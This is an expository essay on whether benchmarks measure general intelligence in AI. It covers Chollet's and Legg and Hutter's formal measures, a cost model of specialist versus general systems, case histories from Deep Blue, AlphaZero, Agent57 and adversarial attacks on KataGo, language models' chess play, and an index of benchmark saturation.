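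The slow learner needs ten times as much training as the fast one and scores about a tenth as much. The specialist needs hardly any training, but its developers built in 98% of the solution, so at most 2% can be missing. If they had built in all of it, D would be zero and the specialist would score zero, however well it performed. Chollet intends this result because he regards skill as the product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. People who define general intelligence by breadth may find it strange that a system that can do everything from the start scores zero.

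Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the right value in every case. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore, but the logician Yuri Gurevich shows in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that a fixed amount can drastically change a ratio. If D is 1/100 in one language, and every program is a million bits longer in another, D becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from very easy to about as hard as possible.

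That second language is perverse, and Gurevich accepts that people could in principle agree on a sensible one. He thinks the formulas can still serve as inspiration, and Chollet's practical advice does not depend on them. Because measuring priors is impractical, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar built-in knowledge and judging a system more intelligent if it needs less practice to reach a given skill.

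### Tasks, abilities and the choice of tasks

Hernández-Orallo draws a related distinction between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. Someone who buys a chess engine can find out how well it plays by testing it on chess, however the engine works. But the owners of a household assistant will want it to do things that nobody has listed, so its evaluators need to know about its abilities, such as reasoning or learning from examples. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Such an ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving.

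*Just aware enough* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of awareness in AI systems, and notes that information about a system's abilities is relevant to how it will behave outside controlled conditions. But abilities are harder to measure than performance. We can observe that a system solved a puzzle, but we have to infer that it can reason, and ANALOGY shows how that inference can go wrong.

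Mastering a fixed suite would be better evidence of general intelligence if its tasks represented the full range for which that ability matters. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can do this, and they examine how researchers chose the tasks in practice. The creators of GLUE asked colleagues informally for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. By Raji and colleagues' count, four of the eight main tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another or making similar inferences, and none specifically tests how people use context to convey more than they literally say. One of the creators of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only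 about 1% from China.

Raji and colleagues conclude that adding tasks to a benchmark suite will not make it a measure of general ability, but their examples support a somewhat narrower conclusion. A finite random sample can represent a much larger population, as in opinion polls. But nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from, and a suite ten times longer would repeat its designers' biases if they chose the tasks in the same way. Even so, a biased suite can be informative if it is very hard to do well on without general ability.

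### The cost of preparing for many tasks

Hernández-Orallo himself grants that the number of problems in a benchmark somewhat limits specialisation. We can make this precise with a simple model of costs. Suppose a specialist costs c per task, while a general method costs F to develop and then v for each task. For N tasks, the specialists cost cN and the general method costs F + vN, so the general method is cheaper when

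N > F / (c − v)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general method takes 500 person-years to develop and another 0.05 for each task, while a specialist system takes 2 person-years per task. The general method then takes less work once there are at least 257 tasks. For a suite of 1,000 tasks, it would take 550 person-years, compared with 2,000 for the specialist systems. If a team with limited money mastered such a suite, it probably didn't do so by building a thousand specialist systems. This is the best reason to think that mastering a broad suite is informative, and it applies even if the suite isn't a fair sample of tasks.

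With the same figures, specialists take less work than the general method on a short suite. Fifty specialists would take 100 person-years, about a fifth of what the general method would require. The result also depends heavily on c. If automated training cuts the work per specialist to 0.5 person-years, the general method takes less work only beyond about 1,111 tasks. On the suite of 1,000, specialists would then take 500 person-years and the general method 550. Automation can therefore make it practical to prepare task by task for a suite that was once too broad, even if the suite itself doesn't change.

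The model also leaves out methods that are neither fully general nor limited to one task. Suppose the 1,000 tasks fall into 20 families, such as board games or translation, and that building a solver for one family takes 10 person-years plus 0.2 for each task. The total is 20 × 10 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 400 person-years, less than either of the other options. The resulting system could handle new board games but might fail at anything outside its 20 families. With 40 families, the total would be 600 person-years, and the general method would take the least work. So a suite's variety matters more than the number of tasks, and a thousand similar tasks may be little harder to prepare for than a few dozen.

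Developers may also be unable to build a general method at all. If nobody knows how, F is effectively infinite. Either no system would then master a broad suite, or specialists and family solvers would, and their mastery would not show that anyone had built a general system.

### Whether the system or the training process is general

Even if the general method is available and a team uses it to master the suite, the team may not have a general system. In the theoretical model, the method is defined only by a large fixed effort and a small effort per task, and a good training process fits that description too. The 500 person-years might go into software, computers and a staff who know how to collect data for almost any task and train a model until its scores are high. Each further task would then take little effort. The process could produce a thousand specialists, or a single model with a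 thousand trained skills, and neither would need to be able to do anything else.

Chollet's theory makes room for this possibility by separating the process that acquires skills from its products. An algorithm that creates and trains neural networks for games belongs to the first category, and a finished network for one game belongs to the second. People tend to run the two together, he thinks, because in humans they come together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, presumably with abilities that they also use to learn other things. (He gives the same explanation for the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.)

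Setting a 1,001st task can help show whether the generality is in the system or in the process used to develop it. If the system succeeds after reading a description or seeing a few examples, at least some of the generality is in the system. If the developers have to gather data and train it again, the generality may all be in the process. Scores on the original thousand tasks could be identical in both cases. The distinction is less sharp if the system can collect its own data and train itself or a successor without human help, since the process is then part of what the developers have built. Such a system would still have to be tested on a task the developers did not prepare for.

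The cost argument still holds in a weaker form despite this objection. Mastery of a very broad and varied suite is evidence that the system is not a collection of hand-built specialists, and it suggests that something in the laboratory is general. But in Bayes' rule, P(M | not G) can stay high if G refers to the trained system, because a good training process may give a non-general system an excellent chance of mastering a list of tasks its developers know. Training on a thousand varied tasks may well make a model better at others too, but the cost argument gives no way to tell how much better.

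### Every computable environment

Developers can prepare for a fixed suite because it contains a finite number of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, propose a test with infinitely many. They describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and include every environment a computer program could generate.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent what earns rewards, so it has to learn this as it goes along. Its success V in an environment μ is the total reward it can expect, which is at most 1. For an agent π, the measure is

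Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary because one cannot take a plain average over infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58.

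A specialist scores very low on this measure. If specifying chess takes 1,000 bits, chess has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so even a perfect chess program, such as an idealised Deep Blue, gains practically nothing from chess and scores little in other environments. Legg and Hutter also say that testing an agent repeatedly does not spoil the test, because the agent has no particular subset of environments to adapt to.

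The average score on a suite has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure. Hernández-Orallo writes this form as a weighted sum of expected performance over problems. A fixed suite includes only a few dozen or a few thousand problems, with weights that its designers choose, and doesn't measure performance on the infinitely many others. Suites of fixed questions also leave out the learning that Legg and Hutter require of an agent while it interacts with each environment.

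It is still logically possible to prepare for this infinite test. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of environments must carry all but a hundredth of the total. An agent designed to do as well as possible on that list would score within 0.01 of the best possible agent. Such an agent resembles Block's machine, since the list would presumably be enormous and nobody could identify it in practice. As in an ordinary suite, then, breadth makes preparation harder but does not rule it out.

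The measure also has practical problems. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K is uncomputable and suggest replacing it with a quantity that also counts a program's running time. The weights also depend on the idealised computer that runs the programs. If someone designed a computer with a two-bit command for chess, chess would get a quarter of the maximum total weight and Deep Blue would look much more intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple computers to make little difference for very capable agents, but the example shows that even a universal test involves some choice of tasks. Chollet rejects a universal scale and would choose the tasks openly. He thinks tests should cover the tasks that matter to humans, because we can meaningfully assess only those.

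### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that researchers should give up generality as a goal. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This objection is weak because, as Hernández-Orallo explains, the theorem roughly requires a problem and its opposite to be equally likely, which is implausible for real-world problems. Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour simple environments, don't meet the requirement either. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent with finite resources can't perform strongly on everything computable, but one agent can still score higher than another without being good at everything.

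They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of generality. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. The number of possible skills is unlimited, so they think testing them one at a time would never end.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect resistance to their claim that humans are not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains never have enough, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, since Hassabis and Musk are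 describing what brains could do if their resources were unlimited, which Goldfeder and colleagues do not assume.

Switching to adaptability only partly solves the testing problem, because evaluators still have to choose tasks for the system to learn. If developers know those tasks, they can build in most of each solution beforehand, and the system will appear to learn almost instantly, as the specialist with P = 0.98 would. So a test of learning speed needs either tasks that the developers haven't seen or the kind of control for priors that Chollet recommends. It also needs an account of which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave that to others.

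Their proposal changes what counts as a failure. Critics of benchmark suites cite the dispatcher with its specialists as a system that scores well but isn't intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues think the best AI will often consist of specialists with engineered coordination between them, and they note that some large models already route each query to a subset of their parameters. They would accept a dispatcher with fifty specialists, provided it could quickly acquire another.

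## Case histories: chess engines and the Atari games

Chess was for decades the best-known test of machine intelligence, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Researchers later adopted a suite of Atari video games as a test of more general competence, and in 2020 an AI system beat the human standard on every game in it. In both cases developers knew the tasks in advance, so the results show what preparation for known tasks can achieve but do not establish that the systems could handle unfamiliar ones.

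### What researchers expected of chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who developed one of the first chess programs, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, listed what chess involves: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning, evaluation, redefining the situation, and several kinds of learning, including study from books. Chollet quotes this list to show that researchers expected a chess program to need all these abilities. That is a little unfair to Newell, who was addressing psychologists. He thought they ran too many small, unconnected experiments, and he suggested chess as one complex activity they could all study in people. He conceded that chess leaves out important mental activities, because "no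 task is universal". He also suggested building a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experimental tasks, or take a standard intelligence test, which is closer to today's benchmark suites.

Newell's list reasonably describes how people play chess, but a machine does not have to play the same way.

### How Deep Blue won

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by three of the machine's designers, explains how it worked.

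Deep Blue's basic method was tree search. The program considers each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then scores every final position. It works backwards from these scores to find the best first move, assuming that each side always picks its best option. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking ahead twelve moves (six by each side) leads to about 35¹², or 3 × 10¹⁸, final positions. At Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions a second, searching them all would take about 850 years. But once the program has found one good reply to a bad move, it can skip the other replies. At best, this leaves about 4 billion positions, which would take half a minute. In three minutes Deep Blue could usually search every line to a depth of about twelve moves, and it followed forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further.

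Most of Deep Blue's computing power came from special-purpose chips, according to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). An IBM computer with 30 ordinary processors searched the first few levels of the tree and passed the rest to 480 of these chips, each of which could examine at least 2 million positions a second. The part of the chip that generated moves was an 8 × 8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board.

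The chips also scored the positions. They recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and roughly added up the values. For example, a rook earned a bonus for being on a column with no pawns in its way. It earned about half that bonus if a pawn blocked the column but could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon move aside. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. People chose and tuned most of the patterns by hand, with some help from two automated tools. Slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give the aim of putting on the chip every evaluation term found in chess books. After the 1996 defeat, the team spent most of its time on this scoring system and added patterns to fix specific problems in the games Kasparov had won.

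Deep Blue also used stored openings and endgames, but these don't explain its 1997 victory over Kasparov. Grandmasters, mainly Joel Benjamin, compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine's choices towards popular and successful openings. A lookup table recorded whether each position with five or fewer pieces was lost. None of the openings prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the match, and the endgame tables did not play a critical role.

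Deep Blue therefore did some of the things on Newell's list, such as search and evaluation, but its designers did most of the learning. They studied its defeats and the chess books, then changed the machine. Epstein draws the same contrast in a 1999 paper: game-playing programs had matched the best humans at many board games, but human players "learn, plan, allocate resources" and combine several kinds of knowledge.

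### What Deep Blue's skill was good for

Some of this work was reusable. The search methods came largely from earlier programs, and they suit most two-player games with clear rules and no hidden information. The ordinary processors could run any software. But the custom chips were "not general purpose processors", and the team couldn't add a new chess pattern to them after manufacture or adapt them to draughts. The 8,000 patterns and the opening book had no use outside chess. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither the program nor this knowledge applied beyond similar board games.

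We would still be right to think that a person who played as well as Deep Blue was intelligent, because people have to learn chess. A child who takes up the game has to follow an explanation of the rules, remember earlier games and work out why a plan failed, and the same abilities are useful at school. A person without general learning ability is very unlikely to become a grandmaster, so playing at that level is strong evidence of the ability. It is weak evidence in Deep Blue's case, because a machine without the ability had a good chance of playing that well once a team of engineers and grandmasters had supplied what it lacked.

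Chess grandmasters have shown that they can learn one difficult skill, so they could probably have learned others, though they aren't necessarily good at everything.

### One method, many players

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is the best test of whether a machine that teaches itself is more general than one with hand-built knowledge, such as Deep Blue. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with a single method, starting from only the rules, and beat the strongest programs at each.

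1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A tree search uses these suggestions to examine possible continuations and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays many games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

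In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero dropped the built-in rules as well. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, and it could learn both board games and Atari games.

This method used no hand-written chess knowledge, so it doesn't fit the critics' description of a programmer solving each test for the machine. But each trained network played only one game. DeepMind had to train a new network from scratch to play Go, and the chess network could not take a Go board as input. Hernández-Orallo (2019) similarly observes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that systems that learn Atari games use a general-purpose technique but "have to relearn from scratch when the game changes slightly".

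AlphaZero is evidence of a fairly general method, and that evidence has grown stronger since 2019, when Chollet remarked that, as far as he knew, the method had found no use outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices (AlphaTensor, 2022) and to prove mathematical theorems (AlphaProof, 2024). In each case, though, people had to restate the problem as a kind of game with automatic scoring and then train a new network, so these successes don't show what the chess network can do.

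### The Atari suite

The clearest example of a mastered suite is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They include Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge. In the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, a program receives the screen images and the score and chooses joystick actions. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the environment's creators' reasons for regarding it as a test of general competence: the games are varied, each is interesting enough to represent situations that might arise in practice, and independent companies designed them. Independent design matters because it kept AI researchers from shaping the games to suit their methods.

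The usual measure compares a program with both a human player and random play:

human-normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

A score of 100% means the program equals the human. In Skiing, random play earns −17,098 points, the human earned −4,337 and a perfect run earns −3,272, so a perfect run scores only 108%. In the shooting game Beam Rider, MuZero scored 27,469%. A few scores this high can hide complete failures in other games, as the comparison with DeepMind's Agent57 shows.

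| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |
| Mean score | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median score | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean with every game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark score on all 57 Atari games. MuZero had higher mean and median human-normalized scores than Agent57, but it played Venture no better than chance.

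Earlier systems did poorly at two kinds of game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so a beginner gets no hint of what to do. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which action caused it. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing at once. They differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards, and some receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. A controller tracks which ones score well in the current game and uses them more often. In Skiing, it soon settles on one that gives distant rewards a lot of weight.

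Agent57 used the same general settings for every game but trained on each one separately. It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames of practice each, and on Skiing only after 78 billion. At the console's 60 frames a second, 5 billion frames is more than two and a half years of continuous play, and 78 billion is 41 years. In DeepMind's 2015 Atari study, the professional tester who set the human scores practised each game for about two hours, so those scores may be well below what people can achieve with more practice.

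The amount of practice needed has since fallen sharply. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a modified Agent57 that beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames each, or about 75 days of play. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet thinks, this is a real improvement in the learning method. But the developers of both systems knew the games and could refine their methods in response to the scores. The Agent57 team reported how each of its changes affected performance on ten of the games, including those on which earlier systems had done worst. Part of the improvement might therefore be specific to these games.

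### What Atari skill carries over to

The method behind Agent57 trained 57 separate players, one for each game in the suite. A program that picked the right player would combine them into a single system that has mastered the suite, but that system would have no player suited to a 58th game. The training method could probably learn many such games, but only after a great deal of practice.

Even small changes to a familiar game can make a trained program play worse. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that mostly made them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle with the ball, so a program can locate the ball from the opponent's paddle. They made the opponent stand still while the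 ball travels towards the player. This shouldn't matter to a player who is watching the ball, but many trained programs do much worse.

They also tested about 130 people, each on one game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice and a scored session on the original, the participants did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the best of the standard learning systems, lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15, and the others usually lost more. However, IMPALA started from a very high level, and it still scored above expert humans on average across a larger set of altered games. The researchers did not test Agent57. It may well have similar weaknesses, since its developers trained and scored it on the same unaltered games, but its score on the suite cannot confirm this.

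Studies of transfer between games have had mixed results. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that training on one version of a game often helps with other versions. The benefit seems smaller between different games. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022), programs that trained on ten Atari games before training on new ones did little better than programs that started from scratch, perhaps because what is learned in one game is of little use in another. In *MHWA* (2026), a more recent model received a small amount of expert play from each of five games outside its original training. The benefit was "meaningful but not uniform". On Gravitar, the model got 46% of the way from random play to the level of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system.

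The suite's variety therefore achieved less than its designers hoped. Developers had to find one method that worked on all 57 games, including the hard ones, but they could do so without building a single player whose skill at some games helped it with others.

### Weaknesses in superhuman players

A high score can also be misleading about skill at the benchmark's own task. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions in April 2019. It played a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, by Chollet's count. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days some non-champion teams had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet takes this as a sign of brittleness. Most opponents never found the weakness, however, and Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 public games, or 99.4%, by OpenAI's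 count.

A deliberate search can find serious weaknesses even in a superhuman program. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

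This opponent plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo responds too late. Human experts have learned this attack and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. An earlier version of the attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. After blocking that trick, the researchers trained a new opponent, which discovered the ring attack. Further training against the ring attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

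Wang and colleagues report a similar result for a program other than KataGo. Another team trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that examined 800 positions per move, and 90% when the copy did not search.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents predicts how it will do against similar opponents, but not against one designed to exploit it. These results don't show that KataGo is bad at Go, and they are only indirect evidence about generality, since intelligent people also have blind spots, which magicians use. But a person who lost a large ring of stones three times in a row would probably start to watch for rings. A fixed copy of KataGo can't learn from its defeats, so the same trick will work again.

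### Language models at the board

Unlike Deep Blue, general-purpose language models can write programs, translate and do mathematics, but they have played chess rather badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives the best model it tested a rating of 758 on a scale calibrated to chess.com, about the level of an average online player. In *ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, none of 13 models beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that the newer Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash played much better than the previous generation.

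Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, examined whether this skill extends to unfamiliar positions. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds: common ones that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, new ones reached by 20 random legal moves from the start, and scrambled ones with pieces on random squares. The rules are the same in all of them, so a player who has mastered the rules should rarely make an illegal move in any. At their lowest reasoning settings, two recent models did so at these rates:

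| Model | Common positions | New positions | Scrambled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's figures need some care because nearly half of the moves counted as illegal were answers in unreadable notation. However, Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they scored the moves in a different notation.

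More reasoning helps a lot. In common positions, GPT-5 at a moderate setting lost an average of only about 0.12 pawns' worth of advantage per move, which is the standard of an advanced human player. In scrambled positions it lost about 3 pawns' worth, with illegal moves counted as a loss of 10 pawns, even though it wrote about five times as much before answering. Leela Chess Zero, a specialist program based on AlphaZero's method, lost about half a pawn in the same positions. So a narrow system can generalise better within its own field than a broad one does. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the scrambled positions, which may simply be harder, so the decline in the quality of legal moves is weaker evidence than the illegal moves.

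Tracking the board over a whole game seems to be a related difficulty. ChessBench (2026) scores models on this, and in July 2026 it gave GPT-5.5 0.89 and Claude Fable 5 0.76. It puts anyone who knows the rules at about 1. The models played at novice level, but their play improved sharply when outside software tracked the position for them. This suggests that the models know more about chess than their unaided games show.

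Unfamiliar games can be harder still. ARC-AGI-3 is a 2026 benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Pleiss and colleagues note that the leading models scored below 1% when it came out. Scores at release can go out of date within months, but this one shows that in early 2026 these models, despite their wide range of skills, could not yet work out an unfamiliar game from scratch.

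Language models have acquired a wide range of abilities without mastering chess. Their poor play does not show that they lack general intelligence, since many people also play badly. It does weaken the old expectation that skill at chess and general ability go together, which Deep Blue had already weakened by mastering the game despite having few other abilities.

### What case histories can and cannot prove

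Deep Blue mastered chess, a task long associated with general intelligence, without being generally intelligent. Agent57 supports the critics' claim more directly, because it mastered a whole suite of 57 varied Atari games with separate players that could each play only one. One example is enough to prove that a system can master even a suite this large and varied without general intelligence.

Games are ideal for training a separate player for each task because they have clear rules and automatic scoring, and a computer can simulate billions of frames of practice at modest cost. Legal advice and household repairs lack these advantages, so a suite that included them might be far harder to master one task at a time. The Atari games are also more alike than their subjects suggest, since they all use the same screen and joystick.

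A handful of famous cases also cannot show how common it is for a system to master a benchmark without being general. People retell the story of Deep Blue because the contrast between its chess and its other abilities is so striking. A system that mastered a benchmark and then did well at everything else would make a less memorable example. To estimate how often non-general systems master a suite, one would need to look at many benchmarks and many systems, including little-known ones.

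## The record of benchmarks reaching their ceiling

Language benchmarks offer a larger sample than a few famous games, since researchers have published hundreds of them and developers report scores on the popular ones with almost every new model. Many have saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to distinguish them. This can happen because developers found shortcuts or because their systems became more capable, and the scores look the same either way.

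### From the Winograd challenge to FrontierMath

Programs took about eight years to come close to human scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the source of the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011. At its only formal contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. In 2019 researchers took a language model already trained on a large amount of text, trained it further for the test on about 40,000 similar sentences, and reached about 90%. People scored 92% in one study.

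GLUE appeared in April 2018 with a best score of about 70 out of 100. The human score of 87.1 came from crowd workers with only brief training, and a model passed it in June 2019. By then its successor, SuperGLUE, had launched with two of the old tasks and some harder new ones. The best system scored 71.5 at launch, compared with 89.8 for people. Models from Microsoft and Google both passed the human score in January 2021.

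MMLU, released in September 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. MMLU's creators estimated expert level at 89.8%, partly from top candidates' exam results. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, which made 32 attempts at each question. The best scores have since levelled off at around 92%. That is probably close to the real ceiling, because "Are We Done with MMLU?" rechecked a large sample and estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

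The next two benchmarks were meant to last longer. For FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI commissioned original problems that can take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. In November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of them. Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields, and the best models at first scored below 10%.

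| Benchmark | Launched | Best early score | Human standard | Time to reach it | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 2011 | 58% (2016) | 92% | about 8 years, to within 2 points | about 90% (2019) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | 14 months | about 91 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 20 months | about 91 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate) | 39 months | about 92% |
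| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | none | 22 months to near the ceiling | 98% on its hardest tier |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | none | – | 37.5% (November 2025) |

The FrontierMath figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. It is for Tier 4, a group of especially hard problems that Epoch AI added in 2025, so the first and last scores in that row are for different problems. The Humanity's Last Exam score is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro without tools. It is a year old, and current models probably do much better. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, apparently a variant of the exam.

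Later benchmarks did not always reach their ceiling sooner. MMLU lasted nearly three times as long as GLUE, presumably because it was much harder for the models of its day. The meaning of "human level" also varies from row to row. It ranges from the performance of briefly trained crowd workers to an estimated score for experts across 57 subjects, which no single person could match.

### An index of saturation

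Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) chose the benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by set criteria rather than fame. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major developers and added others from widely cited papers. They kept those with clear scoring, regular use and up-to-date leaderboards, then added more to fill gaps in the types they wanted to compare. The final set has 60 text benchmarks, including all those in the table above except the original Winograd challenge.

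For each benchmark they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would often produce on a test of limited length. They estimate it as

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

where m is normally the number of test items, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead. If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap equals one standard error, the index is 0.37, and at two standard errors it is only 0.02. They call saturation high from 0.7 upwards and very high from 0.9.

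Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items.

1. The reduced sample size m is √10,000 = 100.
2. The two terms are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, which add up to 0.1636.
3. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.040, or 4 percentage points.
4. The gap of 2 points is about half of that, so R = 0.49 and R² = 0.24.
5. The index is exp(−0.24), or about 0.78, which counts as high saturation.

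With all 10,000 items, the standard error is one-tenth as large, R is 4.9, and the index is about 0.00000000002. The same five scores then show that the benchmark separates the models very well.

Using √n instead of the full sample size strongly affects the results, and it isn't a standard statistical correction. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. With the full sample sizes, the benchmarks rank similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stay in the same one of five categories. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. Using all 500 items in the formula lowers the index to 0.14, which would count as low saturation despite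 the near-perfect scores.

The index measures whether a benchmark separates the leading models, not whether they have solved its task. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling, but the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't show whether scores meet that requirement. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though the best model scored about 79%. A test on which five models all scored 10% would have an index of 1. Humanity's Last Exam had an index of 0.22 because 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth.

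### What the sixty benchmarks have in common

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Substituting the full sample size can only lower a benchmark's saturation index, so under the usual formula at most 29 would fall in these two categories, and probably considerably fewer.

Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years. The average index was also higher for the older group, at 0.60 compared with 0.51. Neither difference was statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues modeled all the factors together. Their sample may understate the effect of age, because benchmarks that developers had abandoned would often lack a current leaderboard and so be excluded.

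The other consistent predictor was size, with larger test sets showing less saturation. Some such relationship was bound to appear, because the index itself depends on size. For the same two scores, more items mean a smaller standard error, a larger R and a lower index.

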